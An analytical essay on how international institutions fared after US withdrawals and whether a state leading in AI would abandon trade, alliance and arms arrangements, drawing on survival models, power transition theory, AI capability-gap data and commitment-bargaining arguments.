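The Trans-Pacific Partnership would have covered about 40 percent of the world economy. After the United States left in January 2017, the other 11 countries suspended 22 provisions, many of which American negotiators had wanted, and signed the rest as the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) in March 2018. They suspended the provisions rather than deleting them, partly so that the United States could rejoin.

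The United States hasn't joined the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade pact, which has grown slowly without it. Britain joined in December 2024. The 12 members now produce roughly 15 percent of world output and have nearly 600 million people, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council. At a meeting in Hanoi on 27 November 2026, they agreed to open talks with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, with Britain leading the Philippine negotiations (Business Quarter, *Britain leads Philippine CPTPP accession talks*, 2026). Others, including China and Taiwan, are waiting (La Nación, Costa Rica, *Mientras Costa Rica frenó su ingreso, ocho países avanzan*).

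Countries that apply can take years to join, or decide not to. Britain took nearly four years. Costa Rica finished its negotiations in May 2026, but in November its new government told the members that it would not sign (La Nación's *Esta es la carta con la que Costa Rica comunicó decisión*).

The pact has preserved trade rules that would otherwise have disappeared when the United States left. It has not replaced access to the American market, which was the main attraction for exporters such as Vietnam. A closer link with Europe would do more to make up for that loss. Ministers from the pact and the European Union met in March 2026 to discuss supporting rules-based trade, according to DFAT's *2026 CPTPP-EU Joint Ministerial Statement* (2026), but they did not merge their markets.

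### Health and climate bodies

The WHO lost its largest contributor, the United States, which had supplied about a sixth of its money. In May 2025 its members approved $4.2 billion for its main programmes in 2026 and 2027, down from a proposed $5.3 billion, and agreed to raise their own membership fees by 20 percent. The higher fees covered only part of the gap, so the WHO had to cut staff and programmes. Two weeks after Trump announced the US withdrawal, Argentina announced that it would leave too, but most members stayed.

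In the same month, WHO members adopted a treaty on preparing for pandemics. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American exit may have made agreement easier by removing a member whose preferences were far from everyone else's. They also warn that the treaty will cover less of the world and that the WHO will have less expertise. Whether the exit made agreement easier is hard to check, because the talks began in 2021 and governments had settled much of the text before Trump returned to office. Governments also left the most contentious question, how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex.

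No country followed the United States when it first left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, and the agreement still had 194 parties after the second American exit in January 2026. In June 2025 governments raised the core budget of the UN climate secretariat by 10 percent, to €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027. Bloomberg Philanthropies, a private foundation, promised to cover the American share of about 22 percent. China's share rose from 15 to 20 percent.

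A foundation can afford to rescue a secretariat, but the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in poorer countries, needs far more money. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled $4 billion in unpaid American pledges to the fund, nearly fifty times the secretariat's two-year budget. No other donor has offered to replace that much.

### Do withdrawals spread, and do they kill organisations?

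The best evidence on survival comes from *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), which covers 532 organisations between 1909 and 2014 and checks the results with data up to 2020. It counts an organisation as dead if the organisation fell below three members, went ten years without a full meeting or closed its secretariat, but not if another body replaced or absorbed it. By this definition, 136 died.

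The two researchers then used a survival model, which estimates how an event changes an organisation's risk of death in a given year. They compared organisations that had received notice of a withdrawal the year before with those that had not, allowing for region, purpose, size, the world wars and other differences. The results below are their estimates converted into multiples of the normal risk.

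| Withdrawal announced the year before | Estimated risk of death, compared with no such exit | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 times | No |
| Each extra member leaving | 1.3 times | No |
| A founding member | 5.3 times | Yes |
| An economically powerful member | Close to zero | Yes |

The last result is surprising. Of 51 organisations that lost an economically powerful member, 44 survived and only five died. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think such an exit can push the remaining members to reform or bring them closer together. But an estimate this extreme usually means that no organisation in the data died in the year after such an exit. That is encouraging, but it falls well short of showing that powerful states' departures protect organisations. Powerful states also belong to many large, well-established bodies, which are less likely to die anyway.

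The founder result also rests on few cases, since a withdrawal came before only 7 percent of the deaths. Some founders may have left because the organisation was already failing. The United States and Brazil, for example, declined to renew their membership of the International Tin Council in 1982. It collapsed after tin prices fell, and closed in 1990. (This case sits awkwardly with the article's statement that none of the 12 organisations the United States left between 1919 and 2011 died.)

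The United States is both a founder and an economic power in most of the bodies it is now leaving, so the two results point in opposite directions. The results also don't show whether an organisation still does anything useful. The WTO, which the United States never left, would count as alive in this study even though its appeals court has no judges.

When one country withdraws from an international organization, others usually do not follow. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year, and most involved one country with its own complaint. About half of the countries that left later returned. Other members are more likely to follow when a powerful state leaves, though countries that leave around the same time may be acting on a shared grievance rather than following one another.

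The UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. It cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland gave extra money. Britain then left in 2012, and eight other countries, including Denmark, followed by 2017, though the agency survived. Whether a study of UNIDO finds recovery or one exit leading to others therefore depends on whether it covers the first few years after the American exit or the period from 2012.

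### Whether middle powers can do the work

The new arrangements mostly depend on middle powers, the countries ranking below the United States and China. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that any restored or new order will have to come from middle powers, regional institutions, and networks of officials, companies and private organisations. He thinks the major powers are poor candidates because their leaders have nationalist aims, concentrate decisions in small circles of loyalists and make promises that others find hard to believe.

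Kahler's best evidence is from trade. In the 1930s, countries answered American tariffs with their own, but in 2025 and 2026 most of them sped up trade agreements with each other instead. He notes that the United States accounts for a smaller share of world trade than many Americans think, which made this easier. The example applies less well to security, because no group of middle powers has a comparable alternative to American military protection.

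The Atlantic Council's *Don't fall for the middle-power mirage* argues that older coalitions of middle powers worked because the United States brought them together. Some of the newer middle powers are authoritarian and have little interest in the order's liberal rules. The dispute over the digital trade agreement supports this doubt about whether middle powers can act together, because Singapore defended a plan that Brazil and Pakistan questioned. A Carnegie Endowment report (2026) is more hopeful about a loose network of middle powers, but only if it includes regional powers from the global South. These are the countries least likely to agree with Europe on what to preserve.

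Middle powers seem most likely to succeed where a group can go ahead without every state and the dominant power's contribution is modest, as with appeals in trade disputes. They will find it much harder to replace large sums of aid or a security guarantee.

### Building military independence

European governments have begun to reduce their military dependence on the United States, though this can be hard to distinguish from compliance with American demands. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to spend 5 percent of national income on defence and related needs by 2035. Trump had demanded that figure, so the pledge was a concession, but it could also leave Europe better able to refuse him later.

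What Europe buys is better evidence of its aim than how much it spends. American aircraft and missiles need American parts and software, so buying them keeps Europe dependent. A €150 billion European Union defence loan programme generally requires at least 65 percent of the value of components to come from Europe or Ukraine, which looks much more like an attempt to become independent. But Europe still relies on the United States for intelligence, satellites and most of its nuclear deterrent, and will probably need a decade or more to replace them.

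*After the rupture* (Dworkin, Loss and Puglierin, 2026) describes a United States that is retreating as guarantor of the order while asserting its dominance by force. Its European allies have reason to arm against Russia because of the retreat, and to worry about the United States as well because of the displays of force.

### Four combinations of leader and challenger

These responses could end American dominance without a major war. In power transition theory, the danger of war comes from the attitude of a rising challenger, and the leader is assumed to be satisfied with the international order. Without that assumption, there are four cases, because the leader and the challenger can each be satisfied or dissatisfied.

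| Leader | Challenger | What power transition theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Satisfied | A peaceful transition, even at parity |
| Satisfied | Dissatisfied | The greatest danger of war, around parity |
| Dissatisfied | Satisfied | Nothing, because the theory rules the case out |
| Dissatisfied | Dissatisfied | Danger from the challenger, with no account of what the leader adds |

The standard example of a peaceful power transition is the one from Britain to the United States. *China, Anti-hegemonism, and the Scope for International Law* (2026) cites the arbitration of 1872, in which Britain agreed to pay about $15.5 million for damage done by Confederate warships built in British yards. The rising United States used international law to gain influence gradually, and the two countries never fought over leadership.

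A dissatisfied leader facing a satisfied challenger reverses the usual roles in Organski's theory. He argued that war requires a state that is both strong and dissatisfied, and a dissatisfied leader is always both. Taken literally, his reasoning would make war most likely when the leader is furthest ahead, not near parity. But a leader that far ahead can often change the rules through pressure alone. War would then depend on whether any state was willing to fight for the old rules, and a rising challenger can usually wait instead.

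If two great powers are both dissatisfied with the international order, it matters whether they want the same changes. Two that dislike foreign interference in their own regions might agree to leave each other alone, at the expense of smaller neighbours. Two that claim the same sea or island are much more dangerous to each other.

Researchers cannot test these cases with the usual data, which record every leader as satisfied. It is also unclear which of the last two rows of the table fits China and the United States. China's economy is about two-thirds the size of the American one at market exchange rates, below the 80 percent conventionally treated as parity, but it is larger after adjusting for prices. China supports many UN institutions and votes with most other members, yet it rejects the South China Sea ruling and claims Taiwan.

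### Fighting to stop a rival, and fighting to change rules

A leading state may start a war to stop a rival from overtaking it, even if it has no complaint about the rules. Suppose the United States and a rival disagree over something worth 100 to each of them, such as control of a region, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning now, it can expect 80 − 10, or 70, from a war. If its chance later falls to 50 percent, the rival could expect 50 − 10, or 40, from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, leaving the United States at most 60. The United States therefore does better to fight now. The rival would gladly promise it 75 permanently to avoid the war, but could not be held to that promise once it was stronger.

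Writing *q*₁ and *q*₂ for the leader's chance of winning now and later, and *c* for each side's cost as a share of what is at stake, the leader prefers war to any later deal when

*q*₁ − *q*₂ > 2*c*

In the example, 0.3 is greater than 0.2. If the cost doubles to 20 each, the right-hand side becomes 0.4 and the leader no longer necessarily prefers war. The calculation leaves out immediate concessions by the rival, which would also make war less attractive. Nuclear weapons raise *c* enormously, which is the main reason to doubt that a leader would deliberately start this kind of war against China.

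A leading state that uses force to change rules wants a new right, such as a right to remove hostile governments in its region. It can establish that right by attacking a weak state, so its target is usually not a rival, as it would be in a preventive war. It is most tempted to do this when its advantage is large and secure, whereas preventive war becomes tempting as that advantage shrinks.

### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

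On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela, seized Nicolás Maduro and took him to New York to face drug charges. The United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and in 2026 it started a war with Iran. Kahler notes that it acted against Iran both times without the support of the UN or its traditional allies.

Both countries have economies less than 2 percent the size of the American one. Neither was about to overtake the United States, so these were not the wars that power transition theory describes. They may still be linked to China, which bought most of the oil that both countries exported, and the 2025 National Security Strategy promised to keep outside competitors from controlling important assets in the Western Hemisphere. But the United States also invaded Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003, when China was far weaker, so it does not need a rising rival as a reason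 to attack a weak state.

The attack on Venezuela looks more like an attempt to change the rules. The strategy's "Trump Corollary" asserts a special American role in the hemisphere, which implies a right that other states do not have. But the administration defended the seizure itself as the arrest of an indicted man, a justification based on special circumstances. If Washington later treats the operation as a precedent, and other governments start to accept it as one, the case that it is revising the rules will be much stronger.

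The war against Iran is a less clear case. If the aim was to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, the war was preventive, but its target was a weak state that might become harder to attack, not a rival for world leadership. The United States also repeated the Bush administration's claim that a state may strike before a threat has matured. It may therefore have been both trying to protect its freedom of action and stretching the rules on when states may use force.

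Monteiro's explanation of why a sole great power often fights weaker states fits both attacks at least as well as any theory about a dissatisfied dominant power, and it applies whether or not that power wants new rules. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Early accounts of the decision to attack Iran, which Kahler quotes, suggest another cause of war. Advisers who had doubts deferred to Trump's confidence that the war would be quick and decisive. Kahler argues that leaders who surround themselves with loyalists hear less about what their opponents can do, and he sees the same problem in Moscow and Beijing. That kind of misjudgment could start a war between great powers whatever their relative strength, even when the balance would otherwise have led both governments to prefer waiting.

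## Whether an AI leader would discard existing arrangements

Domestic politics explains American conduct since 2017 better than growing advantage does, but the advantages were fairly modest. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to give one country a much larger advantage. The argument that such a country would turn against the existing order has four steps.

1. One state becomes the AI leader, meaning that its developers hold a clear lead in the most capable systems.
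2. The lead raises what that state can get on its own.
3. Alliances, trade rules and arms agreements therefore become less useful to it.
4. It drops them or rewrites them.

Any of these steps can fail. A country might lead in AI without gaining much power from it, or it might gain a great deal of power and still depend on foreign chip factories.

### How large the American lead is

American companies make the best closed models, which customers can use but not download, while the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. The gap between these models is a rough proxy for the gap between the two countries, although companies in either country may have stronger unreleased models.

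*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) examines when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. A model from the American company Anthropic had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Anthropic's newest model scored 368.

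The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which has more direct military uses. In October 2026, Barry compared China's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives figures from similar tests for two periods.

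| Ability | Source | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | Early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Cyber | AISI | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber | AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber | Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The sources use different tests, so only the two AISI figures can be compared directly, and they suggest that the cyber gap narrowed.

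The American lead over China is much larger in computing power than in AI models. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. So far, this sevenfold advantage has produced a lead of several months in models.

A short lead could still become a long one if AI speeds up AI research. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to find out whether this was happening. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent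 of the current acceleration. METR's estimate of the speedup falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

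Faster research widens a lead only if the follower doesn't speed up too. Suppose a Chinese developer is three months behind and keeps improving at the same rate, while its American rival starts improving twice as fast. The lag would grow to seven and a half months after one year and thirteen and a half after two. If both doubled their rates at the same time, the lag would shrink to about six weeks.

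The public record looks more like the second case. On Raschka's scale, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Chinese developers have either accelerated too or become better at copying. The gap could be different for unreleased models, which METR could partly see and Raschka could not. The first step of the argument therefore holds in a weak form. The United States has a clear lead, but there is little public sign that it is growing.

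### Whether a lead could defeat nuclear deterrence

Some writers think even a short lead in AI could be enough for a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI systems able to do research could compress decades of military progress into a few years. He compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with far better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. He suggested that new sensors might find nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, and that swarms of tiny drones might disable them.

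If that worked, the AI leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep that position. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also treats this as a serious possibility, but argues that rivals probably would not wait for it. It predicts that a threatened state would sabotage the leader's AI projects, starting with cyberattacks and perhaps going as far as missile strikes on data centres. In that case the lead might never become decisive.

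Patell and Guest (2026) caution in *Demonstrating Restraint* that it is not at all clear a decisive strategic advantage is possible. They cite forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that a sole possessor of powerful AI would probably not get one, because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reached a similar conclusion in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of a rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos at almost the same moment, then shoot down any missiles the rival still launched. The rival could meanwhile build decoys, add weapons or move them more often.

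A simple calculation shows why "nearly all" is such a hard standard. If a rival has *n* missiles and each has a chance *s* of both surviving the attack and getting through the defences, the chance that none gets through is

(1 − *s*) raised to the power *n*

Suppose *n* is 300 and the attacker destroys each missile with 99 percent reliability but has no defences. Three missiles would survive on average, and the chance that none did would be about 5 percent. Defences that stopped 90 percent of the survivors would raise the chance of complete success to 74 percent, leaving a one-in-four risk of losing at least one city. To cut that risk to 1 percent, the attacker would need *s* to be about 1 in 30,000. It would also need to be confident in that number without having tested the whole system in war.

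The calculation treats each missile's fate as independent. An attacker that disabled the rival's command system might stop all the missiles at once, which is probably the more promising route for an AI leader. But the rival could prepare for that too, for instance by letting submarine crews launch if they lose contact with their government.

The doubters have the stronger argument if the lead is only a few months, as it is now. That would not be enough time to build and deploy the sensors, drones and interceptors, even if AI designed them quickly. Aschenbrenner's case depends on AI progress becoming so fast that a few months' lead in AI produces a lead of decades in military technology, and nobody can rule that out from current data.

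Rivals may also act because they fear the leader will gain a decisive advantage, even if it never does. Patell and Guest point out that a government could consider nuclear escalation worth the consequences if it thought its country's survival was at stake. This would reverse the usual roles in a preventive war, since the state falling behind would start it.

A leader can break most rules without defeating nuclear deterrence, though. Nuclear weapons can protect a country from conquest, but they can't secure it low tariffs or a fair hearing at the WTO, which depend more on economic strength.

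### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how an AI leader could become dominant without attacking anyone. In recent history countries have grown roughly exponentially, so two that grow at the same rate stay the same size relative to each other. If AI and robots could do most work, a country could turn its output directly into more labour, and growth might speed up as the economy got larger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

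*Y* = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output, *t* is time in years and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* × *Y*, so the larger economy always grows faster. If the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and *k* is 0.0005, the leader grows at 3 percent at first and the rest of the world at 2 percent.

| Year | Leader's output | Output of all others | Leader's share |
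|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output soon after year 33, so it can describe only the period before physical limits take hold. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much.

The leader also has to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, and if the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form a larger economy and outgrow the United States. Forethought thinks an AI leader could exceed half. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise in US output relative to everyone else's would take the US share from a quarter to about 70 percent.

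The most serious objection is that technology spreads. Other countries can copy what the leading country has to discover, and much of the copying would happen through ordinary business. American AI systems would be most valuable when combined with factories, machines and workers, most of which are in other countries. If an American company sells AI services to German manufacturers, the first advanced robots may be built in Germany, and each generation of robots would then build the next one there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies.

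One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that spying and copying happen at human speed, so they might not keep up with research done by AI. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it. But the recent record of Chinese models does not support the idea that copying falls behind when research speeds up, at least at the speeds reached so far.

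Forethought tentatively concludes that an AI leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that tightens existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. This undermines the third step of the argument, because the most plausible route to economic dominance requires the leader to keep its allies.

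Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks when a temporary lead would fade and when it would grow. His model for RAND, an American research organisation, has a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they own. Wider use produces data that improve the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. If hardware is plentiful and the technology does not improve itself, the lead grows when

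*β* × *ρ* > *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

where *β* is how strongly use improves the technology, *ρ* is how strongly better technology increases use, and the two *λ*s are the rates at which the follower closes the gaps in technology and in use. Suppose those rates are 0.15 and 0.20 a year, so their product is 0.03. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows. If both are 0.15, their product is about 0.02 and it fades.

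Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. When the leader had a six-month head start and capital could move quickly, its income was at least 100 times the follower's after 20 years in 53 percent of runs. The gap grew more slowly in another 27 percent and closed in the remaining 20 percent.

These percentages depend on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew the rate at which a technology gap grows or shrinks by itself from between −0.30 and 0.50. Any positive rate makes the lead self-reinforcing, so the gap grew by assumption in about five-eighths of the runs. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a positive rate. The model is more useful for showing how much depends on whether better AI keeps making its owner's research faster than everyone else's, which is unknown.

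The simulations also give followers a reason to act early. Sytsma simulated a follower that waits until the leader's income is five times its own and then tries to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing progress, but in only about 12 percent of the runs with it.

### What an AI leader would still need

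An AI leader would depend most on the arrangements that supply its chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Forethought argues that no country could make advanced chips alone without a massive short-term fall in productivity, because it would have to rediscover what the others know. The United States is paying TSMC and others to build factories in Arizona and elsewhere, which will slowly reduce this dependence. Until then, breaking promises to Taiwan or the Netherlands could disrupt the chip supply that the lead depends on.

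American AI companies want revenue from foreign customers, and if Washington stopped the sales, Chinese competitors would take some of the business. But those customers also depend on American AI. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that if the boldest predictions about AI came true, countries without their own frontier systems would have very little economic or political leverage. An AI leader would then keep its export markets while paying less attention to the rules that govern them.

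A country that led in AI would still need its allies' bases because of where they are. American missile warning relies on radars in Greenland and Britain, and American ships and aircraft in East Asia rely on bases in Japan. A leader that tried to track every Chinese submarine would at first need more access to allied ports and coastlines, since most of its new sensors would have to go near China. The leader might nonetheless demand that its allies pay more for the bases or accept less say over how they are used.

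A lead also gives little protection against accidents and misuse elsewhere. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to write working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Because the model is open-weight, people all over the world can run it, and the United States cannot withdraw it. Better American systems could help defenders repair software faster, but only an agreement with China, or pressure on it, could keep Chinese companies from releasing more dangerous models. This problem arises sooner after each advance if the American lead is shorter.

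### A modest lead and a decisive one

A lead of several months in AI gives a state better alternatives to existing arrangements without making it self-sufficient. Voeten's model of bargaining in the Security Council suggests that such a state will usually stay in those arrangements and demand better terms. If the United States held such a lead, for example, it might offer its chips and models to countries that buy American goods or keep Chinese equipment out of their networks.

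If a country led so decisively that AI could replace everything its partners supply, it would lose nothing when they withdrew. Even a very patient government would then gain nothing by keeping its promises to them, though it might still keep some rules out of principle or because its voters or courts insisted.

The present case lies between the two, since the United States has a modest lead and some of its officials and companies hope for a decisive one. In the running example, expecting a decisive lead later does not give the leader more reason to break its promises now. Suppose the leader expects that from some future date it will lose nothing if its partner withdraws. It can break the rule today, gain 4 at once and lose 4 a period until that date, or it can wait and take the 4 when the date arrives. Waiting is better if the leader puts a weight above 0.5 on the next period, which is the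 same compliance threshold as before, however near or far the date is.

A reasonably patient leader would therefore keep its promises while it needed its partners and break them afterwards. The partners could infer very little from its good behaviour in the meantime about what it would do later. Partners who understood this would want to leave or demand guarantees while the leader still depended on them, which is one reason a leader might try to bind itself beforehand.

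### What the United States has done as AI leader

The United States first supported international work on AI and then largely turned against it. In March 2024, under Joe Biden, it drafted the first General Assembly resolution on safe AI, which passed by consensus. In February 2025, under Donald Trump, it and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 countries signed, including China. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

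In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The same month, the United States declined to endorse principles on military AI at a summit in Spain, though it had endorsed earlier texts in that process. But it did sign the New Delhi AI summit's declaration, which was voluntary and put more weight on adoption and economic growth. The United States seems to object most to bodies that might acquire authority over American companies.

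In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. It acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main forum for coordinating such controls, where Russia could block a decision. It then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar restrictions. China complained to the WTO, and the United States answered that the controls were a matter of national security.

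The Trump administration has loosened some of these restrictions and tightened others. In May 2025 it scrapped a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. In August it agreed to let the American company Nvidia sell a weaker chip to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of a much better one for 25 percent. Relaxing a security rule in return for a share of the revenue looks like the extraction that Walt describes. But according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, which had been renting access abroad to chips they could not import.

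The United States has also begun to negotiate with China directly. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

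The American position at the UN comes closest of these to rejecting rules, but most of those rules do not exist yet, and opposing a new panel isn't the same as discarding an old arrangement. With its export controls, the United States is making rules selectively, since it decides who may buy and expects other countries to enforce its decisions. The talks with China look like ordinary rivalry, in which two competitors try to limit shared dangers without giving up any advantage, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War.

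The AI lead explains little of this. The United States drafted the 2024 resolution when its lead over China was probably no smaller than it is now, and its position changed after a new president took office. The new administration also left health and climate bodies for reasons unrelated to AI. The export controls do depend on an advantage, but mainly on US and allied control over chips and chipmaking machines. That control depends partly on Dutch and Japanese cooperation, which has given Washington a reason to keep working with those allies. The talks with China are more consistent with a small lead than a large one, because a government far ahead would have less to fear from Chinese systems and less to gain from an agreement.

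A better test will come if AI begins to replace something a partner now supplies. If AI enabled American factories to match TSMC's, for example, the United States would have less need to protect Taiwan's chip industry. If its commitment to Taiwan then weakened, that would be evidence for the argument. Disputes over tariffs or UN panels would not be evidence, because the United States had them before it led in AI.

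## Whether an AI leader can bind itself in advance

If partners expect the AI leader to break its promises once it no longer needs their help, they will want a guarantee while it still has something to lose. Patell and Guest examine the most demanding such promise, that the United States would never use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could do so easily. They call this "trampling" and the policy of credibly ruling it out "restraint". The United States would adopt restraint for its own benefit, because a rival that expected trampling might start a preventive war. It made similar choices during the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, accepting that the forces would be less useful for winning a nuclear war.

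Promises about tariffs or alliances carry lower stakes but face the same difficulty, because the leader makes them at one level of power and has to keep them at a much higher one. Promises often fail when circumstances change. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that countries that have agreed to share medical supplies come under great pressure to keep those supplies for themselves once a pandemic starts.

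### Why a sincere promise may not last

In what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, the gains from breaking a promise outgrow the penalties. A fine of $100 billion would matter to the United States today, but much less if AI had made its economy ten times larger. Other countries would also find it harder to collect the fine, and dominance over them would be worth more.

The type shift problem is that a government's intentions may change after it makes a promise. In game theory, a player's "type" is a characteristic that other players can't see, which here is how much a government would want to exploit a decisive advantage. A government that means what it promises will eventually leave office, and officials who stay may change their minds once dominance is within reach. Their past conduct is weak evidence of how they would use that dominance, because nobody has ever held that much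 power. Ordinary politics can also change a country's aims quickly. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice since 2016 and left it twice.

Patell and Guest work out how much of this risk a rival would accept. If it could start a preventive war, it will hold back only if

*r* ≤ *K* ÷ *L*

where *r* is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time it has the advantage, *K* is what the war would cost the rival, and *L* is what the rival would lose if the leader trampled it. If the war would cost it 20 and trampling would cost it 100, it will accept a risk of up to 20 percent. A promise that has to last for decades can easily fail this test. If each new president has a 10 percent chance of being aggressive, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one of the next three will be.

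This condition applies to promises that depend on a government's good intentions. A penalty large enough to stop an aggressive government would still work after a change of president.

### Why spending money proves little

The political scientist Kai Quek sorts costly signals into four kinds, according to when a state takes a loss and whether the loss depends on what it does later. Patell and Guest apply his scheme to restraint and add a fifth kind of commitment, which removes the option of trampling.

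| Commitment | When the leader pays | Example | Would it stop an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at risk | Only if the loss exceeds the gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money for research on making AI systems follow rules | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Funding that research every year | No |
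| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the payment if it keeps the promise | Assets that a third party holds | Only if the likely loss exceeds the gain |
| Foreclosure guarantee | Varies | AI systems that cannot help with an attack | Yes, if it cannot undo the guarantee |

A public pledge binds a government only if someone will punish it for breaking its word. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually respond to a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, which matters little to a state that no longer needs their help. Patell and Guest think the leading state would still lose something, because countries that might have admired it would fear it instead, but they doubt that this loss would be enough to bind it.

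Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive government has more to gain from looking peaceful than a restrained one does, and so would be at least as willing to pay them. In an ordinary crisis, by contrast, a government that mobilises its army shows that it cares about the dispute, since one that cared less would not think it worth the expense.

Suppose the United States would lose 30 in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government would later gain 100 by trampling its rival. A restrained government would pay up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 130, because peace saves it 30 and lets it take the 100 later. It would therefore match any payment a restrained government would make, so the rival would learn nothing from the payment. The payment also has no effect on the later decision, since the money is gone whether or not the leader keeps its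 promise. Paying in instalments has the same flaw.

### How large a bond would have to be

Placing assets in escrow, where a third party holds them, is more promising because the leader loses them only if it breaks its word. Let *G* be what the leader gains by breaking the promise, *R* what it loses in reputation, *B* the value of the bond and *q* the chance that it really forfeits the bond. The leader does better to keep its promise if

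*R* + *q* × *B* > *G*

which means that the bond must exceed (*G* − *R*) ÷ *q*.

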